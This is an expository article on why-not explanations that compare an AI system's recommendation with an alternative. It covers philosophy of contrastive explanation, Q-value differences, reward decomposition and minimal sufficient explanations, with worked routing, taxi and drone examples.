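# Why-not explanations: comparing an AI system's recommendation with an alternative

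## How a system arrives at a recommendation

Many computer systems choose an option for a person or advise them which to take, such as a route, a film, a work schedule, a medical treatment, or a manoeuvre for a ship or car. The option the system infers to be best is its recommendation. A user who had another option in mind will often want to know why the system did not pick it. An answer that compares the two is a why-not explanation.

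A navigation app may suggest an odd detour when a driver expects the usual road across town. *Why is My Route Different Today?* (Schild, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a street fair 20 blocks away, outside the part of the map on the screen, can cause this. The driver sees no reason for the detour, ignores it, and ends up on a complicated drive around the fair. The paper also gives a real example from Seattle, where the shortest path crosses the Route 520 bridge but the routing engine recommends a considerably longer one along the I-90 motorway because of heavy traffic on the bridge.

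The explanation a designer can offer this driver depends a good deal on how the system reached its recommendation. *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations* (Nunes and Jannach, 2020) covers 217 studies of systems that give advice and explain it. In most of them, the method for producing the explanation was closely tied to the method for inferring the advice, and only 11 approaches worked independently of it. Systems mainly infer recommendations by applying rules, scoring each option on the current situation, or predicting the future reward each option will bring.

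### Rules

A rule-based system stores rules that state what follows from given conditions. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) gives three such rules for a self-driving car. The car may normally drive through an intersection if the light is green. It must stop if pedestrians are crossing. It may not drive through an intersection with a stop sign unless it has stopped first. To decide what to do, the system checks which conditions hold. If the light is green and pedestrians are crossing, the car stops, because it is only permitted to drive but is obliged to stop.

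Rules can also conflict, and a system then needs a way to decide which to break. Merhout and Inclezan's program for scheduling hospital nurses assigns a penalty to each violation and looks for a schedule that avoids penalties. The penalty for understaffing a shift is 5 points plus one for each missing nurse, so a night shift with one nurse where the rules require three adds 7 points. Splitting up a nurse's two weekly days off adds 3, which reflects a judgement that this threatens the hospital less than understaffing does.

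A rule-based system can explain a recommendation simply by printing the rules it used. Early expert systems, which stored specialists' knowledge as rules, did this. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) calls the result a trace explanation and reports a standard complaint about it: a list of rules tells the user little about the system's general goals or its strategy for solving the problem. A trace also covers only the reasoning that led to the recommendation, so a driver who asks why the system didn't choose the usual road gets a list of reasons for the detour.

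Rule-based systems dominate the older literature. Of the studies that Nunes and Jannach reviewed, 79 described systems that used rules to infer their advice, and 61 of those date from the 1980s and 1990s. Another 51 described machine learning systems, which learn from data how to choose. Their search ended in August 2016, so these counts describe the history of the field better than its present state.

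### A score for each option

A routing engine treats the road network as a set of segments, each with a current driving time. A closed road gets an infinite time. The engine adds up the times along the possible paths and recommends the path with the lowest total.

In a small road network from Schild and colleagues, the recommended route changes with traffic. The direct road always takes 100 units of time. The other route has two legs, each of which takes 49 units when the road is clear and 51 in traffic. Its total is 98 units on a clear day, which is faster than the direct road, and 102 in traffic, which is slower.

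The totals of 100 and 102 are enough to choose a route, but the driver cannot tell from them which traffic mattered, and on a real map thousands of segments may be slow at once. Schild and colleagues therefore look for the smallest amount of delay that would keep the recommended route a shortest one if every other road were clear. In the small network, the detour's first leg has many parallel roads, which all lead into the same second leg. Delay on that second leg alone raises every version of the detour to 49 + 51 = 100, which is no better than the direct road, so the explanation can mention only that stretch of road. The same method identifies the bridge in Seattle.

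Systems also use scores of this kind for outcomes less tangible than travel time. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024) gives the example of online advertising, where the system estimates how many clicks each advertisement can be expected to bring on the page a user is viewing. In the simplest version of the problem, the choice of advertisement does not affect which page comes up next, so the system can treat each choice separately.

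The score often adds together quite different things. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) concerns self-steering ships supervised by a human, where the system weighs several costs to decide how to avoid a collision. The paper acknowledges that the raw cost values may not mean much to the supervisor. Its method therefore finds the cost on which the recommended manoeuvre most improves on the alternative, converts it into a more meaningful measure, and states that measure in a sentence. A score that works for choosing an option may be of little use for explaining the choice, and this problem is worse when the score is a forecast.

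### Expected return

The route engine can score a whole route because the whole route is available to it. In many other decisions, such as when a car changes lane or a robot picks up a tool, each choice changes the situation in which the next one arises, and the benefit of a good first move may appear only much later. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with such sequences of decisions. Sutton and Barto (2018) set out its vocabulary in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*.

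The system that learns and decides is the agent. At each step it receives a description of its situation, the state, and selects an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and finds itself in a new state. The designer uses the reward to define the task: an agent that is to escape from a maze might get −1 for every step it spends inside. The rule by which the agent picks an action in each state is its policy. Formally, a policy assigns to each state a probability for every action available there. (Merhout and Inclezan use the same word for a norm such as the duty to stop for pedestrians, which is something else.)

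One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. When the charge is low, the robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1, and recharging earns nothing. If the battery runs flat, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. A system that compared only the next reward would therefore never recharge, as long as waiting sometimes brought in a can. Yet recharging may well be the right choice, because a robot with a full battery can search without risk of getting stranded.

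To capture this, the agent aims at the return, the total of all the rewards from now on, and usually it discounts the later ones. If R₁ is the reward on the next step, R₂ the reward on the step after, and so on, the return is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1. A reward on the k-th step is multiplied by γ^(k−1). Discounting keeps the total finite in tasks that have no natural end, and it encourages the agent to reach its goal sooner. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* interprets a discount factor of 0.9 as assuming a one-in-ten chance, at every step, that the task will end there. If γ is 0, the agent considers only the next reward, so the can-collecting robot again never recharges.

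Since the agent cannot know exactly what the future will bring, it works with an expected return, an average over the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the expected return if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy from then on. In symbols,

Q(s, a) = the expected value of G, given state s, action a, and the policy thereafter.

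The agent can learn these values from experience, for instance by averaging the returns that followed each action. Once it has good values, it takes the action with the highest Q-value. Sutton and Barto point out that an agent with the optimal Q-values conveniently does not need to know anything about the states that an action leads to, because the Q-value already takes account of them. This also limits Q-values as explanations, because the agent can choose correctly without keeping any record of the future outcomes that a Q-value summarizes.

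The highest Q-value does not always explain an agent's choice. While it is still learning, an agent may deliberately choose a different action. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value most of the time and a random one in a small fraction of cases. The answer to "why not the other action?" is then sometimes chance. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes between methods that estimate values and derive a policy from them and methods that represent the policy directly and adjust it to earn more reward. A system that uses the direct approach may have no Q-values to report unless its designers estimate them separately.

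The three ways of inferring a recommendation overlap. The nurse-scheduling program starts from rules, but its penalties work as a score. The total travel time of a route is a kind of return, with each minute on the road as a small negative reward and no discounting. The agent's case differs because the number depends on a forecast of events, including the agent's own later choices.

### A worked example

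Suppose a delivery vehicle is at a junction and can take road A or road B. It receives a reward of 10 when it arrives and nothing on any other step. It arrives on the third step if it takes road A and on the fifth if it takes road B. The discount factor is 0.9, and every outcome is certain, to keep the arithmetic simple.

Road A: 10 × 0.9² = 8.1

Road B: 10 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 6.56

The vehicle takes road A, since 8.1 is more than 6.56. The numbers settle that much completely.

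The size of the gap, about 1.54, is harder to interpret because it has no clear unit and depends on the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two values would be about 9.80 and 9.61, and the gap would shrink to about 0.19, though the roads and the delivery would be the same. Road A would still have the higher value, as it does with any discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. But if road B led to a reward of 13 instead of 10, the choice would depend on the discount factor. At 0.9, road B would have the higher value, about 8.53 against 8.1, but at 0.8 road A would, with 6.4 against about 5.32. A user who sees only the final values cannot tell whether the recommendation reflects something about the roads or a setting that an engineer picked.

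The values also don't show what happens on the way. A return of 8.1 could come from a reward of 10 on the third step, a reward of 9 on the second, or an even chance of 20 or nothing on the third. These are very different prospects for whoever is in the vehicle. The values also exclude anything the designer gave no reward for. Road A could run through narrow streets past a school and road B along an empty motorway, and their values would still be 8.1 and 6.56.

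Čyras and colleagues distinguish between asking why a system reached an outcome and asking why it did not reach a different one. *RouteExplainer* (2024), a framework for explaining routes with many stops, addresses the second question. A user can ask why the vehicle goes to stop C next and not to stop D, and the framework works out an alternative route that goes to D next, so that the user can compare the two.

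A why-not explanation for the vehicle at the junction would give the differences between the two roads that account for the choice, such as road B taking two more steps to reach the same destination. A return-based explanation would give each road's expected return, 8.1 and 6.56, either as a single figure or split into parts.

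## What a why-not explanation is and why it is contrastive

The literature on decision support defines a why-not explanation as one that tells the user why the system did not give a particular output. A definition that Čyras and colleagues quote adds that the explanation must hold "given the current input values". For example, a driver who asks "why not the usual road?" already knows which route the system recommends and wants to know what counted against the usual one. The traffic, the map and the destination stay the same, and only the choice of route is in question.

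Philosophers write the question as "Why P rather than Q?", where P happened and Q did not. Much of the literature calls P the fact and Q the foil. For a system that gives advice, P is the recommendation and Q is the alternative. Peter Lipton points out in *Making a Difference* that asking such a question presupposes that P occurred and Q did not. The driver's question names only Q, because she can see P on the screen.

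The answer therefore has to concern the difference between P and Q. A reason that favours both equally cannot explain why the system chose one over the other. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of research on how people explain things to each other, gives the example of a woman who opens a door. "Because she was hot" explains why she opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since the heat was just as much a reason to do that.

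*Lipton and Inference to the Best Explanation* notes that philosophers often trace this way of reading why-questions to Bas van Fraassen. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), van Fraassen used the term "contrast class" for the set of options a question is about. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" can mean why she opened the door rather than leaving it closed, why she opened the door rather than the window, or why Elizabeth rather than Michael opened it. The wording is the same in each case, so context has to show which contrast class the speaker means.

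Merhout and Inclezan summarize a 1990 paper in which the psychologist Denis Hilton argued that an explanation is an exchange between two people and so is subject to the ordinary rules of conversation. According to the philosopher Paul Grice, who had set out these rules, speakers should say what they believe to be true, say as much as the other person needs and no more, keep to what is relevant, and be clear. A full list of an event's causes breaks the rules on amount and relevance. When the question is why P happened rather than Q, the speaker can leave out everything that P and Q have in common.

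People tend to ask for explanations when something surprises them, and the alternative they name is then what they had expected. Miller observes that a user who names an alternative also points to the part of the system she does not understand.

### The difference condition

A spark and the oxygen in the air both cause a fire, but people normally explain the fire by the spark alone. Lipton's 1990 paper *Contrastive Explanation* starts from the view that explaining an event means giving its cause, and its difference condition is a rule for choosing which cause to give. Under this condition, an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart among the events that led to Q not happening.

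In the standard example, Smith contracted paresis, a late effect of syphilis on the brain, and Jones did not. Smith's untreated syphilis explains why he fell ill rather than Jones, but only if Jones did not have it too. If Jones did, the syphilis is still a cause of Smith's illness but does not explain the contrast. Lipton compares this with John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator looks for an unknown cause by comparing a case where the effect occurs with a similar case where it does not. An explainer makes the same comparison to choose among causes.

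A rival account shows why the difference condition requires that the cause have no counterpart. The philosopher David Lewis had proposed citing a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q happened. His example was why he went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. Monash's invitation passes this test, but his wish to be among friends fails it, because he had good friends in both places. If Oxford had also invited him, Monash's invitation would still pass, since it could hardly have caused him to go to Oxford, but it would no longer explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. The difference condition rejects it because Oxford's invitation is its counterpart.

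A film recommender can go wrong in the same way. If a user's friend liked films A and B equally, "We suggest film A because your friend liked it" does not explain to the user why the system did not suggest B.

### How the answer changes with the alternative

Lipton takes a case from the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. There is a famine in India. A peasant there blames the drought, and an official of the World Health Organization blames the government, which failed to store enough food. Both are right about the causes, but they have different alternatives in mind. The facts of the example look like this:

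| | Drought | Food reserves | Famine |
|---|---|---|---|
| India this year | yes | no | yes |
| India in other years | no | no | no |
| Other countries this year | yes | yes | no |

The peasant wonders why there is a famine this year rather than in other years. The answer is the drought, not the lack of reserves, because India had no reserves in those years either. The official wonders why there is a famine in India rather than in other countries that suffered the same drought. The drought cannot explain that difference, so the answer is India's lack of reserves.

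The same is true of the delivery vehicle in the worked example above, which took road A because road B reached the same reward two steps later. A third road, C, might arrive on the third step, as A does, but at a depot where the delivery earns 6 instead of 10. With the discount factor still at 0.9, C's expected return would be 6 × 0.81 = 4.86. "Road A gets there sooner" answers "why not road B?" but not "why not road C?", because C is just as quick. A is better than C because its delivery earns more. A one-sided explanation that mentioned A's early arrival and its reward of 10 would contain the material for both answers, but the user would have to work out which part applied to the road she asked about.

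Lipton admits that P and Q will seldom differ in only one respect, and that some differences may favour Q. For example, a recommended road may be faster but more expensive than the alternative. Both facts count as differences under the difference condition, but the condition doesn't specify how to weigh them or whether to mention the one that favours the alternative.

The condition also works best when there are two actual cases to compare, such as Smith and Jones. It is less clear how to apply it to a particle that a field deflects from a straight path, because no second particle went straight. Recommendations are mostly like the particle, since the vehicle takes one road and the other trip never happens. Designers have an advantage over someone explaining a famine, because a system can often work out the alternative from the same input, as a routing engine does for a road it does not recommend.

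*Rethinking Explanations* (2026) turns the difference condition into a formula for systems that reason in description logic, a family of formal languages for stating facts about classes of things. Let J(P) be a set of statements from which the system derives P, and let H(Q) be a set of statements that would have allowed it to derive Q. Lipton's contrastive explanation is then

E = J(P) △ H(Q),

where △ stands for the symmetric difference, the items that belong to exactly one of the two sets. Suppose a system classifies an animal as a beetle because it has jointed limbs and six legs, and would have classified it as a spider if it had jointed limbs and eight legs. The jointed limbs appear in both sets and cancel out. What is left is that the animal has six legs, where a spider would have eight.

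However, the paper finds that the difference alone may not fully explain the contrast, and it proposes two further properties that cover both the similarity and the difference between the two justifications. Lipton made a similar point in a passage that Miller quotes, where he requires P and Q to have largely similar histories so that the differences stand out. If the two justifications share nothing, subtracting one from the other removes nothing, and the user gets two unrelated lists.

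### Whether "P rather than Q" means "P and not Q"

One objection is that the contrast adds nothing. On this view, "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?", an ordinary question about two facts, and explaining why P happened and why Q did not answers it completely. If P and Q exclude each other, the fact that P happened is enough to explain why Q did not. Lipton calls this two-step account the exclusion model and connects it with a 1988 paper by Dennis Temple. If it were right, designers could answer every why-not question by giving good reasons for the recommendation and adding that the system can recommend only one thing.

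Lipton's first reply is that P and Q often don't exclude each other. Smith's paresis, for example, did not prevent Jones from developing it too. The objector could instead explain the two facts separately, but a contrast can have a satisfactory explanation even when the conjunction of the two facts has none. Most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis, so Smith's infection falls well short of explaining why he developed it. It does explain why he did rather than Jones, who did not have syphilis and so could not have developed paresis.

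His other reply concerns cases in which P and Q do exclude each other. Suppose Johnson wins a race at high altitude, where he runs particularly well. Christie does not run well there, but Williams does. The altitude explains why Johnson won rather than Christie, but not why he won rather than Williams. According to the exclusion model, it should explain both or neither, since Johnson's victory ruled out Christie's and Williams's equally.

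The second reply matters more for recommendations, because the options there nearly always exclude each other. It is also hard for the objector to answer. If he insists that a proper explanation of "Johnson won and Williams did not" must mention a difference between the two runners, he is using "and not" to mean "rather than", so the explanation is still contrastive.

Even a complete explanation of P can fail to explain why P happened rather than an alternative. In Lipton's example, the mercury in a thermometer rises. Deducing the rise from physical laws and the conditions at the time would explain why the mercury rose rather than fell, but probably not why it rose rather than broke the glass, because the deduction includes the assumption that the glass held.

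### Whether all explanation is contrastive

Hilton stated the claim most strongly: "Every *why* question thus has an implicit *rather than* built into it." Miller reports that most authors in the area agree, and he writes that people request only contrastive explanations. Gijsbers (2018) treats it as an open question whether an explanation accounts for a single thing or for a contrast between that thing and a set of incompatible alternatives.

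A 2017 study by Seth Chin-Parker and Julie Cantelon gives Hilton's claim some experimental support. When asked to explain why an item belonged to a category, people implicitly contrasted that category with another. But this shows that people often compare when they explain, which is a weaker claim than Hilton's.

Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber reject the claim that all why-questions are contrastive. As Miller reports, they recognize three kinds of contrastive question: why an object has one property rather than another, why it has a property when a different object has another, and why it has one property at one time and a different one later. They add a fourth kind, which asks about a plain fact and has no hidden alternative. People ask it because they are curious about how something fits into the world, and a good answer follows an unbroken chain of causes through time. For example, someone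 who wants to know how a star forms may not have expected anything else to happen.

In *Making a Difference*, Lipton says only that many why-questions are contrastive, which seems to be the most that the evidence supports. Someone who claims that all why-questions are contrastive can always say that the hidden alternative is not-P, but this makes the claim empty. Lipton showed, in a passage that Miller reports, that answering "why P rather than not-P?" amounts to giving all the causes of P, so the contrast doesn't narrow anything down. The weaker claim is enough for why-not explanations, because a why-not question names its alternative and no one has to argue that there is a hidden one.

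Lipton gives a good reason why people so often name an alternative. Asking what made the difference between P and not-P means asking how the past would have differed if P had not happened, which is usually too vague to answer. Johnson could have lost the race in many ways, but it is easier to say what would have been different if he had lost to Christie. Naming an alternative also holds fixed whatever the two cases share, including things the questioner doesn't know about. A driver who asks "why not the usual road?" holds fixed a closed tunnel that lies on both routes, even if she has never heard of it.

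The benefit of a contrastive explanation is clearest when someone wants to fix a problem. Lipton imagines that God gives the owner of a car belching black smoke a complete deductive explanation of the smoke. Many of the causes in that explanation also cause the car to run, so removing one might only stop the engine. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally would point much more directly to the fault.

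### Changing the option and changing the input

A why-not explanation compares two outputs for the same input, whereas a counterfactual explanation states what the output would have been for a different input. *Explanation Ontology* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2020) lists them as separate types, each with its own question. In one of its examples, a doctor using a system that helps treat diabetes asks "Why Drug B over Drug A?" The answer is that Drug A is not sufficient for this patient, who has high blood sugar, and that the guidelines prefer Drug B. For a counterfactual explanation, the doctor would ask what the system would recommend if the patient had a different main problem.

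Čyras and colleagues use "contrastive" broadly, to cover two kinds of question. Suppose a system receives information i and yields outcome o. A user may ask why it yielded o rather than o′ given i, or whether it would have yielded o′ given some other information i′. Their example of the first kind involves a program that plans how to reroute traffic in a telephone network. An engineer asks why the plan goes through a particular data centre. To answer, the program can produce a plan that avoids the data centre and show that the original plan is better on some measure the engineer cares about.

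The most exact definition of a "contrastive explanation" belongs, in the terms used here, on the counterfactual side. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, define it for classifiers, which are systems that sort inputs into classes. Let v be the input, a list of values for features numbered 1 to m, and let κ(v) = c be the class that the classifier κ assigns to it. A set of features Y is a weak contrastive explanation if there is some input x such that

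xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ c.

Changing only features in the set Y can change the output. Y is a contrastive explanation in the strict sense if it is also minimal, meaning that no smaller set within Y is enough to change the output. For a question about one specific alternative c′, the condition κ(x) ≠ c becomes κ(x) = c′.

Their example is a small decision tree, a classifier that tests one feature after another. It has five features and outputs 1 for the input (0, 0, 1, 0, 1). Changing either feature 3 or feature 5 alone is enough to change the output, so there are two contrastive explanations, {3} and {5}. The answer to the plain question "why 1?" is {3, 5}, the smallest set of features whose present values guarantee the output whatever the others are. This illustrates a general theorem that each minimal set that guarantees the output shares at least one feature with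 every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, one could change the output without changing any feature in that set.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev present such a set as an answer to a why-not question, but note that it can also be seen as an answer to "How?", meaning how to change the features to get another output. This may be the right information for someone whose loan application a bank has refused, but it can fail to help someone compare two options. In the delivery example, the vehicle would have taken road B if road A had been closed. This changes a single feature of the input, so the set containing that feature is minimal, but it doesn't explain what makes A better than B when both are open.

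The word "counterfactual" also has two meanings, which Miller distinguishes. In the study of causation, it means a case in which the cause is missing. Writers on contrast also use it for the alternative in a contrastive question, which is an outcome that did not occur. Miller calls this outcome the foil to avoid confusion.

### Working out an alternative the user has not named

When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied that banks are where the money is. This explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than not robbing them. An AI system can make the same mistake when a user asks only "why?", by explaining its recommendation against a different alternative from the one the user has in mind.

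Miller thinks people are good at picking up the intended alternative from language and tone. He suggests that people could also use the requirement that P and Q have similar histories, by favouring alternatives that would have come about in much the same way as P. To identify the alternative, a system could look for the option that would have been normal in the situation, or follow the user's gaze and gestures. It could also predict what the user would have chosen without help and compare the recommendation with that.

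van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, were less hopeful about inference. They studied software agents that help to assign patients to intensive care, a hospital ward or treatment at home when there are not enough beds. Tasks of this kind were too complex, in their view, for an agent to infer the alternative accurately from "Why this decision?". They would offer contrastive explanations where only two decisions are possible, where the alternative is always the same, or where people have time to state it.

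Besch and Gerstenberg, in *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’* (2026), tested how people infer which alternative a questioner has in mind. They wrote five short scenarios, each in three versions. In one, only Frank wants cooler air, the air outside is hotter than inside, and the air conditioning works better than opening the window. Then Sally opens the window, and someone asks why. The questioner might mean why Sally opened it rather than Frank, why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, or why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning.

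The experimenters recruited 200 people in the United States and divided them into four groups of about 50. One group chose what the questioner meant. The other groups never saw the question. They judged the same three alternatives in other ways, so that the experimenters could check which judgement best predicted the first group's choices across the 45 combinations of scenario and option:

| Judgement | What the group answered | Correlation with the chosen meaning | Variance explained on its own |
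|---|---|---|---|
| Prior expectation | What could happen next? | 0.58 | 33% |
| Closeness | What is closest to what happened? | 0.62 | 37% |
| Hindsight expectation | What could have happened instead? | 0.82 | 67% |

Hindsight expectation predicted the choices best, and adding the other two judgements raised the explained variance only from 67 to 72 per cent. A second analysis used each person's choice instead of the percentages and compared the predictions with a baseline that treated all three options as equally likely. Hindsight expectation did much better than the baseline, closeness somewhat better, and prior expectation worse.

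Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that people work out the alternative from what seems likely once they know the outcome. Before Sally acts, Frank is the obvious person to do something about the heat. Once she has opened the window, a listener may suppose that she is hot too, or wants to do Frank a favour, and the question becomes why she didn't use the air conditioning. The result is plausible, but the wording of the hindsight question favoured it. "What could have happened instead?" is almost a request to name the alternative, so agreement between the answers is unsurprising. The three judgements also overlapped heavily, with a correlation of 0.86 between prior and hindsight expectation.

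The experimenters then gave the same tasks to four language models and drew 50 one-letter answers from each model for every scenario and question. Llama-3.1-70B picked the same meaning as most people in 12 of the 15 scenarios, GPT-5.2 in 10, Mistral-7B in 6 and Qwen2.5-7B in 5. Guessing at random among three options would give 5 on average. The two larger models, Llama and GPT-5.2, often matched most people's choice, but their judgements of what could have happened instead explained only 31 and 37 per cent, respectively, of the variance in their own choices. In the analysis of individual choices, none of the three judgements predicted any model's answers better than treating the options as equally likely.

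These models are no longer the strongest available, and they had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. The people and the models also chose from three given alternatives, whereas a real listener has to think of the alternatives and can hear which word the speaker stresses. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that chatbot users may, for now, need to state the alternative themselves. A user who asks "why not the usual road?" already does this, so designers face a harder problem when the user only asks "why?".

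## Explaining by the expected return of each option

A reinforcement learning system can readily answer a why-not question by reporting the Q-values of the recommendation and the alternative. Designers can list the two values or show the difference between them. They can also break that difference down by kind of reward or by when the reward is expected.

Suppose a self-driving taxi can reach its destination by a ring road or by a short cut through narrow streets. Its designers reward it for arriving and deduct points for danger, a rough ride and travel time. The Q-value is 4 for the ring road and 1 for the short cut. The taxi recommends the ring road, and the passenger asks why it won't take the short cut.

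### Listing the values and subtracting them

Listing Q-values takes almost no extra computation, since an agent that chooses by Q-values has to compute them anyway. The designer also doesn't have to guess which alternative the user has in mind, because the list includes every available action. But the numbers mean little on their own. If the taxi received a flat bonus of 100 points on its next step, whichever road it took, the values would rise from 4 and 1 to 104 and 101. The taxi would still choose the ring road for the same reasons, but the two roads would look almost equal.

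Subtraction removes whatever the two options have in common. For an action a and an alternative b in state s, the difference is

Δ(s, a, b) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b).

For the taxi this is 3, with or without the bonus.

The size of the difference can help a user decide whether to follow the recommendation. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, expressed it in words to show intensive-care physicians whether a recommended treatment was much better than the alternatives or only slightly better. If the difference is small, the user would lose little by overruling the system, at least by the system's own estimate. To judge whether 3 points is small, though, the passenger would need to know how much the taxi's options usually differ in expected return.

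### Splitting the difference by kind of reward

In a racing game, a car may swerve to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle, and its Q-values do not show which. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to introduce its method. Designers often build a reward by adding up several meaningful parts. One reward function for the video game Dota 2, for instance, sums more than ten quantities, including kills, deaths and net worth. Reward decomposition gives the agent such parts separately instead of only their sum.

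Let C be the set of kinds of reward and R_c the reward of kind c. The whole reward is the sum of the parts, and the Q-value splits in the same way:

R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a), summed over every kind c in C

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summed over every kind c in C

Here Q_c(s, a) is the future reward of kind c alone. The agent still chooses by the total, but a program can now subtract the values kind by kind:

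Δ_c(s, a, b) = Q_c(s, a) − Q_c(s, b).

Juozapaitis and colleagues call the full set of these differences a reward difference explanation and draw it as a bar chart, with one bar for each kind of reward. For the taxi, the numbers might be:

| | Goal | Safety | Comfort | Time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road (recommendation) | 10 | −1 | −1 | −4 | 4 |
| Short cut (alternative) | 10 | −5 | −2 | −2 | 1 |
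| Difference | 0 | +4 | +1 | −2 | +3 |

The ring road is better by 4 points on safety and 1 on comfort, and worse by 2 on time. Reaching the goal is the largest item in each road's value, but it is the same for both and cancels out. A one-sided explanation based on the ring road's largest item would be that it gets the passenger to her destination, which is just as true of the short cut.

### The fewest advantages that outweigh the disadvantages

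A passenger can take in four bars at a glance, but ten or more would be harder. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which contains the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. The calculation starts by adding up the disadvantages of the recommendation:

d = Σ |Δ_c|, summed over the kinds where Δ_c is negative.

The positive part of the explanation, MSX⁺, is then

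MSX⁺ = the smallest set M of kinds for which Σ Δ_c, summed over M, is greater than d.

If several sets are equally small, the one with the largest sum is chosen. A program can find it by adding advantages, from the largest down, until they exceed d. The taxi's only disadvantage is time, so d = 2. Safety alone contributes 4, which exceeds d, so MSX⁺ = {safety}. Comfort also favours the ring road, but the choice would be the same without it, so the explanation can leave it out.

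Suppose traffic on the ring road increases and its time score falls from −4 to −6.5. The ring road still scores higher overall, 1.5 to 1, but it is now 4.5 points behind on time. Its advantage in safety no longer outweighs that by itself, but its advantages in safety and comfort add up to 5 points, so the passenger needs to hear about both.

A second set, MSX⁻, contains the disadvantages that make everything in MSX⁺ necessary. To find it, the program adds up the advantages in MSX⁺ except the smallest:

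v = Σ Δ_c − min Δ_c, both taken over MSX⁺.

MSX⁻ is the smallest set of disadvantages whose total size exceeds v. With heavy traffic, v = 5 − 1 = 4. The loss of 4.5 on time exceeds this, so time is why safety would not have been enough. With the original numbers, v is 0 and time is again the only member of MSX⁻. The taxi's screen could then display a sentence like "The ring road takes longer, but it is much safer."

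The method does not shorten the explanation when every advantage is needed to outweigh the disadvantages. Juozapaitis and colleagues write that both sets are empty when the recommendation is better in every respect. Read strictly, however, their formula still requires one advantage in this case, because d is 0 and the chosen advantages must add up to more than d. A designer would do better to treat this case separately and tell the user that the alternative has no advantages.

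Omar Khan, Pascal Poupart and James Black published a similar idea in 2009, before it was used with reward decomposition. Their version did not show the user the disadvantages. It assumed that anything left out of the explanation had the worst possible value, so it needed longer explanations to be safe. The 2019 definition instead uses the values the agent predicted.

### Restating the rule and giving a reason

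A Q-value difference on its own compares two options, as an answer to a why-not question should, but it gives no reason for preferring one of them. The taxi's rule is to take the road with the highest Q-value, so a passenger who knows the rule can infer from the recommendation alone that the short cut has a lower value. Telling her that it is lower by 3 adds only how strong the preference is. A doctor would be giving the same sort of answer if she said that she prescribed drug B rather than drug A because she judged B to be better.

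The split difference gives reasons because it shows how the two roads differ. It leaves out what they share, as Lipton's difference condition requires, and it also shows how to weigh differences that favor opposite roads, which the condition doesn't specify. The minimal sufficient explanation lists the disadvantages of the recommended road and just enough of its advantages to outweigh them. It can do this only because the designers have already put danger, comfort and travel time on a single scale.

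One could object that the split difference also restates the rule, only in more detail, since the taxi added up four numbers for each road and the explanation just lists them. The passenger can still ask why the short cut scores so badly on safety, but most good explanations leave a further question open. In Lipton's famine example, one could go on to ask why India had no food reserves.

The better test is whether the answer rules out possibilities that matter to the person asking. A total difference of +3 could come from the numbers in the table, or from differences of 0 on the goal, −4 on safety, +1 on comfort and +6 on time. In the second case, the taxi would be recommending the more dangerous road because it is quicker. A passenger might well accept the recommendation in the first case and refuse it in the second, but could not distinguish the two cases from the total alone.

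Seeing the parts also lets her disagree about something specific. If she is late for an operation and thinks that time should count three times as much, the loss on time becomes 6 and the balance shifts to 4 + 1 − 6 = −1, in favour of the short cut. This assumes that the taxi would drive each road as before. The 2022 survey *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* accepts that explanations based on reward may help laypeople see how an agent's objectives influence its decisions, but finds that these explanations need further steps before anyone can act on them.

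### Splitting the difference by time

The parts in the taxi's table don't show when the rewards arrive. Mark Towers addresses this question in his doctoral thesis at Southampton, *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (2025). In his example, a drone can fly up, to a treasure chest worth 4 points, or down, along a row of four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down, which are close even though the two futures are very different.

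Towers splits the Q-value into the reward expected on each of the next N steps, plus a remainder for everything after that:

Q(s, a) = E[R₁] + E[γR₂] + … + E[γ^(N−1)R_N] + E[all later rewards, discounted].

E[…] stands for the expected value, given the state, the action and the policy. The split is exact because the average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages, even if the rewards depend on one another. For the drone it gives:

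| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down (recommendation) | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up (alternative) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Difference | 0 | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.86 | −2.45 | +0.26 |

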